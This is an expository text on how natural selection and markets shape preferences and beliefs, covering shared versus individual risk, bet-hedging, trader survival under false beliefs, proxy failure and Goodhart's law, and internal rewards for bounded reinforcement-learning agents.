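Neither line experiment found anyone with an anticonformist bias. This is weak evidence against anti-imitation, because everyone made a first choice before seeing the others' choices, so participants had no repeated information to subtract. To test for anti-imitation, researchers would have to show participants the choices of people who had already seen one another's, and rule out other reasons for avoiding a common choice, such as the danger of sharing everyone else's bad luck.

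The misinformed students aimed at the average of what others do, but people may instead aim at the most common answer. If nine people estimate a quantity at 100 and one at 0, the average is 90, but a conformist might prefer to say 100. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, compared these two kinds of conformity using data from an earlier experiment. Participants had estimated the strength of the correlation in a scatter plot and seen up to three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. In many conditions, a model in which people favour tightly clustered answers fitted the revisions better than models in which they take an average.

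The students studied 11 hours on average, but none of them studied exactly 11. An arts student drawn to a cluster would aim at either 10 or 12 hours. With a weight of 5/6, she would study 9.17 hours in the first case and 10.83 in the second, and lose about 0.7 units either way. That is far less than the 25 she would lose by acting on her belief alone, but a single weight could correct her exactly only if she always aimed at the same cluster.

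## Shared risk: when success depends on what others chose

The misinformed student's payoff depended only on her own hours, and her peers mattered because their behaviour carried information she lacked. Other people's choices can matter even to someone who has nothing to learn from them. Economists call a risk aggregate if it simultaneously strikes everyone who made the same choice, and individual if each person faces it separately. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) compares a harsh winter that has a 5 per cent chance of killing a whole population with predators that give each animal its own 5 per cent chance of dying. Each animal is in equal danger either way, but the two risks have different effects on which behaviours spread.

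With individual risk in a large population, selection favours the action with the highest expected number of offspring. With aggregate risk, selection may favour a different action, so an animal with true beliefs whose utility is its own number of offspring can choose an action that selection disfavours.

### Wet years and dry years

Suppose animals live for one year, breed at the end of it, and pass on their way of choosing to their offspring. Each animal must choose between two nesting places, A and B, before it knows whether the year will be wet or dry. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and all the animals experience the same weather.

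| | Offspring in a wet year | Offspring in a dry year | Average | Growth over one wet and one dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All choose B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Three quarters choose A | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 3.125 |

If each animal had its own luck instead of sharing the weather, half of those choosing A would have three offspring each year and half would have one. Their numbers would double annually, and no other choice could match that. With shared weather, a type that always chooses A triples in wet years and only replaces itself in dry ones, so it grows by a factor of about 1.73 a year. A type in which three quarters choose A grows by a factor of about 1.77, although its members have fewer offspring on average. If the two types start with equal numbers, the mixed type will be 7.7 times as numerous after 50 wet years and 50 dry ones.

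If a share x of a type chooses A, it grows over one wet and one dry year by a factor of (1 + 2x)(2 − x), which is highest when x is 3/4. For the general case, let p(s) be the probability of a state s, such as a wet year, and r(s) the average number of offspring that members of a type have in that state. Okasha explains that in models by John McNamara and Arthur Robson, the type that eventually dominates is the one with the highest value of

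Σ p(s) log r(s).

The logarithm appears because populations grow by multiplication, and it turns a product over many years into a sum. Individual luck averages out within each year, before the logarithm applies, so it doesn't slow a large population's growth. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concludes that selection produces less aversion to individual risk than to risk correlated across everyone.

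The expected number of descendants is misleading because most of it comes from rare histories with unusually many wet years. If an animal's descendants always choose A, their expected number after 100 years is 2^100, but 50 wet years and 50 dry ones would leave only 3^50, about 1.8 million times fewer. The mixed type is ahead whenever more than about 45 per cent of years have been dry, which has a probability of about 86 per cent after 100 years and over 99.9 per cent after 1,000.

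### Two minds that support the same mix

One animal that could support this mix knows that wet and dry years are equally likely, but its utility is its number of offspring divided by the population average that year. The table shows how it values each choice, depending on what the others do.

| Share of others choosing A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.17 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 1 |
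| Half | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| None | 1.75 | 1 |

If everyone else chooses A, an animal that values its offspring relative to the others' average prefers B. In a wet year it will have one offspring while the others average three, for a value of 1/3. In a dry year it will have two while the others average one, for a value of 2. The average value is 1.17, compared with 1 for joining the others. Shared risk thus produces anticonformity in an animal that has no false belief and no taste for being different as such. If 60 per cent of the others chose A, it would join that majority, because A would then be worth about 1.04 to it and B about 0.94.

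Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* explains why the relative number is what counts. An animal that adds one offspring to a population of ten contributes 10 per cent of the next generation, while one that adds 1,000 to a population of a million contributes 0.1 per cent. Curry's (2001) *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* treats the choices of such agents as a game and shows that its only Nash equilibrium is the distribution of choices that selection favours. In the example, three quarters choose A at this equilibrium.

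The other animal values only its own number of offspring, but believes that dry years have a probability of 2/3. It expects 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3 offspring from A and 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/3 from B, so it is willing to choose either. In McNamara's general formula, which Okasha reports, the belief such an animal needs is the true probability of each state divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for a wet year and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 for a dry one, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The comparing animal makes the same division in its utilities, so this is another case of the exchange between utility and belief.

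The exchange is exact only while the population keeps to the best mix. The pessimistic animal is indifferent between A and B whatever the others do, so if too many choose A, it has no reason to switch to B. It also needs a disposition to choose A three times in four. A small change in its belief would override that disposition, since it would always choose A if it put the probability of a dry year at 0.6. To match the comparing animal in every situation, it would have to believe that a dry year was more likely when more of its neighbours chose A, as if their choices affected the weather. Its probability for a dry year would have to be 1/3 if they all chose B and 3/4 if they all chose A.

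The pessimistic animal would also choose wrongly when individuals' luck was independent, unless it kept a separate, accurate belief for such cases. The comparing animal would correctly prefer A. If everyone ran the risks of A independently, the population average would be 2 every year, and the comparing animal would value A at 1 and B at 0.75.

A brings three offspring or one with equal chance, while B brings two or one. An animal with true beliefs that counts only its own offspring, and prefers more to fewer, will therefore choose A, however cautious it is and whatever the others do. It is right that A will bring it more offspring on average, but it ignores that its successes come in years when everyone else who chose A also succeeds. Robson finds that selection can favour a gamble that is inferior in the way B is here. To choose B, an animal must either care about what others have or believe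 something false.

The next table shows yearly growth for each combination of utility and belief when the whole population shares it. For the pessimistic animals that value their own number, it assumes they keep to the best mix.

| | Believes dry years have probability 1/2 | Believes dry years have probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Values own number of offspring | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| Values offspring relative to average | 1.77 | 1.67 |

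Animals that compare themselves with others and are also pessimistic do worst because they correct for the shared risk twice, and only a third of them choose A. A pessimistic animal that values its own number loses its advantage if it learns the real frequency of dry years, which experience can easily teach an animal that lives for many years. Relative utility therefore seems the more durable solution, although it requires the animal to notice what others are choosing.

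### Does anyone make a sacrifice?

Animals that choose B have 1.5 offspring on average, while those that choose A have 2. Curry credits William Cooper and Robert Kaplan with showing in 1982 that the best rule for shared risks involves randomising. They called the result "coin-flipping altruism", because the animals that draw the worse option seem to give up offspring for the good of their lineage.

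Grafen replies that nobody makes a sacrifice, because at the best mix A and B give the same expected number of offspring relative to the population. Those who choose B have fewer offspring on average, but they have two in dry years, when each offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation, and this exactly compensates. An individual that maximises its expected relative number therefore has no reason to envy one that chose differently.

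He also rejects the idea that an individual should reduce the variation in its own number of offspring. In his example, wet and dry years are equally likely, and a parent can divide its effort between young that survive only in wet years and young that survive only in dry ones. The population does best when half of the total effort goes to each kind. Parents could all split their effort evenly, or each could toss a coin and put everything into one kind. Tossing coins makes each parent's success far more variable, but because the tosses are independent, about half of the total effort still goes to each kind of young. Selection favours neither method over the other, because it depends on how much the success of the whole type varies from year to year.

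The population can also reach a good mix without anyone choosing at random, if individuals have different preferences. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between one offspring for certain and a shared gamble that gives everyone who takes it the same outcome, either 4 or 0.25 offspring with equal chance. If everyone takes the gamble, the population quadruples in good years and falls to a quarter in bad ones, so it does not grow in the long run. It doesn't grow if no one takes the gamble either. If half take it, the average is 2.5 offspring in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and in the long run the population grows by a factor of 1.25 a year.

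A spread of attitudes to risk can bring this about, with bolder individuals taking the gamble and more cautious ones declining it. Heller and Nehama simulated many such choices and found that a simple spread, from indifference to risk up to fairly strong aversion, achieved 99.85 per cent of the best possible growth. Individuals need not hold false beliefs or care what others do. However, this solution applies to choices between a shared gamble and an option without shared risk. It could not support the mix of A and B, because even the most cautious animal prefers A if it counts only its own offspring.

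### Optimism about private luck

Shared risk can make pessimism useful, but individual risk can make optimism useful. Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, study a model of wishful thinking in which a person chooses what to believe as well as what to do. Believing in good outcomes is pleasant, but the further her belief q departs from the true probabilities p, the more it costs her. She maximises

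Σ q(s) u(a,s) − Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)],

where u is her utility and the second sum is the cost of the distortion. Steiner and colleagues prove that she makes the same choices as someone with true beliefs whose utility is e^u. If u is the logarithm of her number of offspring, then e^u is simply that number. A wishful thinker with logarithmic utility therefore maximises her expected number of offspring, which is what selection favours under individual risk.

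Suppose an individual can have 1.8 offspring for certain, or take a private gamble that brings three or one with equal chance. The gamble is better because it brings two on average. With true beliefs and logarithmic utility, she would refuse it, valuing it at 0.55 and the certain option at 0.59. As a wishful thinker, she raises her probability of good luck from 1/2 to 3/4. This raises the gamble's value to 0.82, or 0.69 after she subtracts 0.13 for the distortion, so she accepts. Her optimism offsets a utility function that is too risk-averse for individual risk.

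If many people take the gamble, 3/4 is also the share of the next generation whose parents were lucky. Someone who estimated the odds by asking young people how their parents had fared would therefore arrive at the wishful thinker's belief.

This equivalence fails under shared risk. Steiner and colleagues find that the best mix then matches the choices of a different imaginary person, who can buy information about the state before choosing and pays more for information that removes more of her uncertainty. In the wet-and-dry example, she would choose A 90 per cent of the time in wet years and 60 per cent in dry ones, or 75 per cent overall. The animals have no such information, and three quarters of them choose A every year. But 90 per cent of the young born in a wet year have parents that chose A, compared with 60 per cent of those born in a dry year. Someone who studied only the parents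 of surviving young might think those parents had partly foreseen the weather.

Steiner and colleagues also calculate how much a false belief costs a type that otherwise chooses its mix to maximise growth. If the true probabilities are p and it believes p′, its growth rate, measured as a logarithm, falls by

Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/p′(s)].

For the comparing animals that believe dry years have a probability of 2/3, this is 1/2 × ln(3/2) + 1/2 × ln(3/4), or about 0.059, which corresponds to the fall from 1.77 to 1.67 in the table. The formula contains no payoffs, so the loss would be the same in any problem where the error was too small to make the type abandon one of its choices altogether.

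### When sharing a risk makes no difference

The argument for a mix depends on the timing of births. In the example, animals commit to a choice for a whole year. Suppose instead that the weather changed at random every half-year, that the animals could choose again each time, and that the growth factors were the square roots of those in the table. An animal that chose B while everyone else chose A would have a relative value of 0.996, slightly less than the 1 it would get by choosing A too. Everyone should therefore choose A, just as with individual risk. Steiner and colleagues note that this is generally true when the periods are short enough.

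In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes study the extreme case, in which births and deaths happen continuously. Robson and Robalino explain that if birth and death rates don't depend on age, a shared risk to those rates does no more harm than an individual one. Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters, which reduce the population instantly, separately from changes in birth and death rates. Robson and Samuelson showed in 2019 that the difference between shared and individual risk usually returns when fertility or mortality depends on age. Most animals must grow up before they breed, so the yearly model is probably the better guide, but individuals don't always do better with individual risk.

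Robson and Robalino describe a laboratory experiment that Robalino ran with Ryan Oprea. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes on a screen, and a laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned money for each box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Participants who faced the laser alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took slightly less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people and one laser decided the outcome for everyone. The drop was about as large as the usual difference in caution between men and women.

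Participants might have disliked risking other people's money. In another version they chose only for themselves, but saw the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser, and the results again suggested an aversion to sharing the risk. Everyone knew how the laser worked, so a false belief about its odds probably doesn't explain the results. The test involved groups of 31 and small sums, and sharing a risk with 30 people has almost no effect on the growth of a large population. Any evolved aversion would therefore have to be a general habit that people also apply where it makes no difference.

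### Unknown odds as shared risks

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and often model it as an unusual kind of belief, such as a set of probabilities with extra attention to the worst. Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, trace it instead to shared risk. They argue that unknown odds are often the same for everyone. For example, nobody may know how effective a new vaccine is, and if it is ineffective, it will fail for the whole population. For any given level of effectiveness, each person's response is a matter of individual luck. Selection would then favour more caution about the vaccine's effectiveness than about individual responses.

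Sadowski and Sarver call the preferences that selection favours in their model adaptive preferences. These follow Robson's rule, but individuals can also choose adjustments that suit the gamble and that an observer doesn't see, such as changing how their bodies use food. Sadowski and Sarver report that the resulting family of preferences includes versions of several well-known models of ambiguity aversion.

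Their theory also changes what counts as a sensible response to news. Ordinarily, a person who learns that something did not happen should ignore what she would have done if it had. Suppose that each animal in the wet-and-dry example tosses its own coin before choosing. If all those that get heads choose A, half of those that get tails should choose A, so that three quarters choose A overall. If those that get heads choose B, all of those that get tails should choose A. So the best choice after tails depends on the type's plan for heads, because other members of the type did get heads.

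Economists have often regarded this dependence as a flaw, and some have modelled it with beliefs that don't follow Bayes' rule. In Sadowski and Sarver's model, beliefs do follow Bayes' rule, and the dependence arises because people care how their own success is correlated with that of others. The model therefore departs from standard theory in the utilities. The theory is less convincing where unknown odds and shared risk don't occur together. A person may not know the odds that a private business will succeed, though its failure would affect hardly anyone else, while a public lottery can have known odds and one result for everybody. People should be more cautious about the lottery if shared risk matters, and about the business if unknown odds matter.

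### Selection by wealth

Markets also select among ways of making decisions, but through wealth instead of births. Traders who invest well have more to invest next time, so their views gradually have more influence on prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that the traders this process favours need not have true beliefs.

Suppose every trader saves the same fraction of her wealth each year and divides it between two assets, one that pays only if the year is wet and one that pays only if it is dry. If one trader puts a share b of her savings into the wet-year asset and another puts in c, a wet year multiplies the ratio of their wealth by b/c, and a dry year multiplies it by (1 − b)/(1 − c). Over many years, wealth shifts to the trader whose division is closest to the true probabilities, where closeness is measured in the same way as the loss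 from a false belief. A trader with logarithmic utility divides her savings in proportion to her beliefs, so if those beliefs are true, no other trader's wealth can grow faster than hers in the long run.

A trader with a different utility function may need a false belief to do as well. Suppose the chance of a wet year is 0.8, the two assets have the same price, and a cautious trader's utility is −1 divided by her wealth. With true beliefs, she would put only 2/3 of her savings into the wet-year asset. If she thought the chance of a wet year was 16/17, or about 0.94, she would put in 0.8 of them, matching the true chance of a wet year. Her optimism would offset her caution, and her wealth would grow faster than that of an equally cautious trader with true beliefs.

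The cancellation depends on prices. If a trader with logarithmic utility and true beliefs held most of the wealth, the prices of the two assets would settle near a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. The cautious optimist would then put 0.89 of their wealth into the wet-year asset, which is too much, while the cautious trader with true beliefs would put in 0.8.

### When accuracy and patience decide

Utility can no longer offset false beliefs when traders choose how much to save and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) show that survival then depends on how accurate traders' beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitudes to risk.

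Let h be the history of wet and dry years up to year t, and q₁(h) and q₂(h) the probabilities that two traders gave it at the start. Let β₁ and β₂ be their discount factors, which measure how much next year's utility matters compared with this year's, and let u′(c) be the extra utility that a trader gets from a little more consumption. If both have traded until neither wants to trade further, then in every history

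β₁^t q₁(h) u₁′(c₁) = K × β₂^t q₂(h) u₂′(c₂),

where K is a constant. Suppose they are equally patient and only the first has true beliefs. As evidence accumulates, q₁(h) becomes larger and larger relative to q₂(h), so u₁′(c₁) must become tiny relative to u₂′(c₂). But if the economy's total output has an upper limit, so does the first trader's consumption, and u₁′(c₁) can't fall to zero. So u₂′(c₂) must rise without limit, which means that the second trader's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

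A fixed utility function over consumption cannot prevent this, because the error compounds every year. To compensate for a false belief, utility would have to multiply the value of consumption by a further correction for every wet or dry year that had passed.

Patience can make up for inaccuracy. When years are independent, the trader who survives is the one with the highest value of

ln β − Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)].

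If wet and dry years are equally likely and a trader thinks the chance of a dry year is 0.6, her error puts her at a disadvantage of about 0.0204 a year. With a discount factor of 0.97, she would still drive out a trader with true beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. If they were equally patient, she would slowly lose. With logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth, she would typically have a tenth of her rival's wealth after about 113 years.

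Blume and Easley also compare traders who learn by Bayes' rule. If the possibilities each trader considers include the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage because they spend less time making wrong forecasts.

### Exceptions to the rule

These results require complete markets and bounded total output. If output grows without limit, the first trader's marginal utility, u₁′(c₁), can fall to zero, and attitudes to risk can again affect who survives.

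In incomplete markets, traders can't bet on every disagreement, and a false belief may increase its holder's wealth by making her save more. Suppose the only asset multiplies savings by 1.2 in a wet year and 0.9 in a dry one. Two traders have the cautious utility function from the earlier example, now applied to consumption, and a discount factor of 0.95. One knows that wet and dry years are equally likely, and saves 96.1 per cent of her wealth each year. The other thinks dry years have a probability of 2/3, and saves 98.4 per cent because she fears being poor. Both earn the same return, so the pessimist's wealth grows by 2.4 per cent a year relative to her rival's, and she eventually owns almost everything. Her false belief makes her richer but doesn't make her better off, because she saves too much by her own utility function. Blume and Easley give other examples in which traders with false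 beliefs drive out those with true ones.

Jaroslav Borovička's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) shows that the accuracy of traders' beliefs may not decide who survives, even in complete markets. The usual formula for lifetime utility adds up separate utilities for each year, which ties a person's dislike of risk to her dislike of consumption that varies over time. Recursive preferences let the two differ. An optimist who invests heavily in risky assets may then earn enough extra return to make up for her mistakes. A trader who has lost most of her wealth may also save more, because she thinks prices set by others offer her excellent bets. Depending on the preferences, the accurate or the mistaken trader may end up with nearly all the wealth, or both may survive indefinitely. Borovička finds that both can survive under plausible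 assumptions, and the false belief then continues to affect prices.

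## What happens when agents pursue proxies

Selection by wealth can make a pessimistic trader rich while leaving her worse off by her own utility function. Conversely, an agent can get plenty of what it wants but do badly by the standard that shaped it. A taste for sweet food presumably spread because sweetness once indicated ripe fruit or honey, and the taste persists now that sugar is cheap. Sweetness is a proxy, a quantity that an agent pursues and that correlated with the true objective in the conditions that shaped the agent.

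The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Organisms act on the desires and habits that served their ancestors, whether or not these still lead to offspring. A couple who use contraception still want sex, and they have no false beliefs about what contraception does. Better information would not bring their behaviour closer to maximising fitness, because they don't want to maximise it.

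The same problem arises whenever a designer has one objective and produces an agent that pursues another. A proxy can stop matching the objective when conditions change. It can also omit something the objective depends on, which matters once the agent can neglect it. And the agent may find a way to raise the proxy that never came up while the proxy was forming.

### Gull chicks, mayflies and modern diets

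Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. The chicks' ancestors had never encountered striped rods, so selection had never acted against a preference for them.

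The chicks lost little by pecking at the rod, but mayflies can lose all their offspring by pursuing a proxy. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) found that asphalt also reflects horizontally polarised light. The darker and smoother the road, the more strongly it polarised light and the more mayflies it attracted. The eggs they lay there dry out and die.

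Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap, where a cue that used to guide animals well now leads them to choose a worse option even though a better one is available. One could say that the mayfly wants water and falsely believes the road is water, or that it wants to lay its eggs wherever light is polarised in this way. Both descriptions fit what it does on the road. Selection could correct the behaviour by changing the mayfly's beliefs, making it better at recognising water, or by changing its desires, making it averse to some other feature of roads.

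In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) housed 20 adults in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered on both diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

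The experiment shows that appetite can lead people to eat more than they need when the food changes. It is weaker evidence that they overeat because processed food tastes better, since participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. It also measured weight rather than fitness, and overeating can damage people's health without reducing the number of children they have.

People can also exploit a proxy's failure for their own purposes. The sweetener aspartame acts on the tongue's sweetness receptors about 200 times as powerfully as sugar. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, point out that sweetness then no longer indicates nutritional value, which is why dieters buy aspartame. The receptors fail at the task they evolved for, but dieters get the taste they want without the calories.

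### Rewarding one effort out of two

A proxy can work perfectly and then fail. Suppose an animal's fitness is √x + √y, where x is the effort it puts into getting sugar and y the effort it puts into getting vitamins. The animal has an appetite only for sugar. As long as its only food is a fruit that supplies both, half of its effort always goes to each. With a budget of 2 units of effort, x and y are both 1 and its fitness is 2, the highest possible.

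Suppose that it finds a source of pure sugar. It puts both units into x, and its fitness falls to √2, or 1.41, a loss of 0.59. With a budget of 10, its fitness would be √10, or 3.16, and the best possible would be 2√5, or 4.47, so the loss would rise to 1.31. In general, an animal with a budget of B loses 0.41 × √B, so the loss grows with the budget but is always 29 per cent of the best possible fitness.

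A larger budget can do more harm if it puts new options within reach. Suppose a substance satisfies the appetite for sugar but has no effect on fitness. Reaching it takes 4 units of effort, and every unit after that satisfies the appetite as much as 3 units spent on real sugar. An animal with a budget of 2 units can't reach it, but one with 10 can satisfy its appetite as much as 18 units spent on sugar would, so it spends everything on the substance and its fitness falls to zero. The substance is worth seeking only with a budget above 6, so an observer who had watched only animals with smaller budgets would have seen no sign of this harm.

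Learning about vitamins would not help this animal, because it doesn't want fitness. But if it falsely believed that both efforts contributed equally to its sugar supply, with the same diminishing returns, it would split its budget evenly and lose nothing. Learning the truth would then make it worse off, as it did for the animal with corrected utilities.

Economists know the two-effort problem from the study of pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, she moves effort to them from the others. Suppose an employee in the example cares equally about both tasks and has 10 units of effort to spend. Without a bonus, she spends 5 on each and produces 4.47. If a bonus doubles the first task's value to her, she spends 8 on it and 2 on the other, and produces 4.24.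 If the bonus makes the first task five times as valuable, she spends 9.6 on it and produces 3.72.

In this example a bonus can only do harm, because her total effort is fixed. In most jobs a bonus would also make people work harder, so the employer has to weigh the extra effort against the distortion. John and colleagues report a recurring result in economic models: rewards should be weaker when employees have more scope to raise the measure without serving the employer's goal. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

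The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. While the animal ate only fruit, its sugar intake predicted its fitness exactly. When it pursued sugar alone with a budget of 2, x doubled from 1 to 2, but its fitness fell from 2 to 1.41.

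### Rats in Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared a plague outbreak and paid residents for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so the officials began paying for tails instead. Residents brought in thousands, but soon tailless rats were running through the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the payments stopped, the farmers let their rats go, and the city had more rats than before.

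John and colleagues use this story to introduce a general theory of what they call proxy failure. A regulator, such as the colonial government, has a goal. It rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Pressure on the proxy to diverge from the goal arises under two conditions:

- The regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents, so that they increase the proxy.
- The proxy and the goal have partly separate causes, so that something can raise the proxy without serving the goal.

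Residents could produce tails without reducing the number of rats, and this was often easier than catching and killing rats. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to contain more such shortcuts, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

Agents can exploit a proxy without having any intentions. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns must crawl to a teat to survive. In 1920 the biologist Hartman reported seeing 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. If the mother is in effect testing her infants for health, speed is her proxy. But an infant with unusually strong forearms can beat a healthier rival, so selection produces newborns with strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body.

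John and colleagues also apply the theory inside a single brain. Bursts of dopamine help signal how valuable an action is and strengthen the connections that lead to it. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug, and other activities lose some of their appeal. The regulator in this case is the system that sets the brain's priorities, and the agents are the patterns of neural activity that compete for the brain's resources. The evidence on addiction is well established, but John and colleagues describe it in a new way rather than adding a new experiment.

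A regulator can respond to proxy failure by requiring a higher level of the proxy, which can start an arms race. According to John and colleagues, mothers in some primates and horses used the level of a hormone early in pregnancy to judge whether an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a version of the hormone themselves, and mothers evolved to require more of it. Embryos now produce enormous amounts, but a higher level no longer implies a healthier embryo.

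Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, because selection on the regulator can limit how far the proxy diverges from the goal. If a firm pays its sales staff per call and they keep calls too short to sell anything, the firm will lose money and may go bankrupt. A bird whose ornaments attract mates but make it too slow to escape predators will leave few descendants. John and colleagues expect failures to last longer where nothing puts the regulator at risk, as in some public institutions.

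### Who has failed, and at what?

In one of several replies published alongside the article by John and colleagues, the ecologist Peter Nonacs argues that two of the biological examples aren't failures. A peahen that chooses a mate with a long, bright tail may have less healthy sons, but if other peahens prefer such tails, her sons will give her more grandchildren. The tail is then an accurate proxy for her reproductive success. He makes a similar point about marsupials. The newborn in the race will become a mother herself if she survives, so selection should favour the balance between strong forearms and general health that gives her the best chance of doing so.

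John and colleagues accept that the peahen chooses well by this standard, but reply that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whose goal is meant. On an island where predators killed every peacock with a long tail, birds would waste less on display and could be fitter on average. Their answer about marsupials draws on the economist Robert Frank. If 18 newborns compete for 13 teats, 13 will survive whether all 18 have strong forearms or none do. All would be better off if they could agree to halve the size of their front paws, but any newborn that broke the agreement would win a teat. Nonacs is therefore right about what is best for each newborn given what the others do, though this competition also makes newborns less healthy, as John and colleagues argue.

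The philosopher Tuomas Pernu argues that addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, but that the dopamine system is working as it should. He suggests judging success or failure from the viewpoint of the larger system that contains both. John and colleagues object that the larger system's goals don't always deserve priority. The market may reward a company with high profits for making its products addictive, but few people would conclude that its customers' own goals matter less.

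Pernu also argues that natural selection can't suffer proxy failure, because it isn't a competitor with a goal that others could subvert. This fits the definition of fitness as reproductive success. Selection acts through the number of offspring animals leave, while the animals pursue proxies such as sweetness and status. An employer or a government, in contrast, bases rewards on a proxy.

Mihnea Moldoveanu, a professor of management, thinks that proxies fail because the agent usually knows more about the task than the regulator does. He imagines a saleswoman who earns a commission of 10 per cent on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on anything above that. If she sells $4 million evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she delays or brings forward the contracts so that they all close in one quarter, she earns $650,000 for the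 same sales. If the firm changes the formula, she may find a way around the new one too, because the firm hired her for understanding selling better than it does.

John and colleagues agree that this is common in business, but say proxy failure can happen without it. The newborn opossum doesn't understand its mother's test, and a drug doesn't outwit the brain. The animal in the two-effort example doesn't need to know more about fitness than anyone else either, because it finds the harmful substance by having a larger budget.

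Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend using several proxies and changing them over time. In the two-effort example, an appetite for vitamins as strong as the appetite for sugar, with the same diminishing returns, would remove the whole loss. But these two appetites would not protect the animal if its fitness also depended on a third nutrient. John and colleagues add that if a regulator combines its proxies into a single score, the agent can still find an easy way to raise it. They cite research on learning programs which suggests that several separate goals, which need not agree, can work better than one when conditions keep changing.

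Other replies led John and colleagues to distinguish two kinds of failure. In open failure, the proxy is a poor guide for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, while in closed failure, pursuing the proxy makes it a worse guide. The mayflies' failure is open, because roads reflect polarised light whether or not mayflies look for it. In Hanoi the failure was closed, because people farmed rats only after they could be paid for the tails. Modern food may involve both. Sugar became cheap for many reasons, but companies also compete to make food that people will keep buying, so they have an incentive to exploit any weakness in human appetites. Selection could permanently correct the mayfly's response to asphalt, but if it changed human appetites, food companies could adapt.

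### Wants that suit a limited agent

A gap between what an agent pursues and what its designer wants can also be useful. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it reward. Designers normally reward the program for exactly what they want. Sorg and colleagues instead looked for the internal reward that led the program to do best by the designer's standard.

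Their main programs have both beliefs and utilities. A program's belief is T(s′|s,a), its estimate of the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Its utility is the internal reward, R. When it plans d steps ahead, it values an action at

Q_d(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + 0.99 × max Q_(d−1)(s′,a′)],

where the sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ it could take there with one step fewer to plan. (Q_0 is zero.) As with the animal and the leopard, the program multiplies a probability by a value, so a change in R may be able to make up for an error in T or for a small d.

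In their first experiment, a simulated bird moves around a three-by-three grid of squares, divided by walls into three corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but it may need to plan up to 8 steps ahead to eat it. If it can't plan that far and is rewarded only for eating, all its actions look equally good and it wanders at random.

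Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a second reward for doing things it hadn't done recently. If it last took an action in a given situation c steps ago, the reward for taking it again is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. With this reward, the bird searches the grid systematically and is more likely to come close enough to a worm to plan the rest of the way.

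For each planning depth, they searched for the best balance between the two rewards and measured the results over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The extra reward didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, because it acted at random whatever its rewards were. It also didn't help a bird that could plan 8 or more steps ahead, which was far enough to remove the limit, so that bird did best when it wanted only worms. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a great deal, and in some cases was worth at least as much as planning two steps further.

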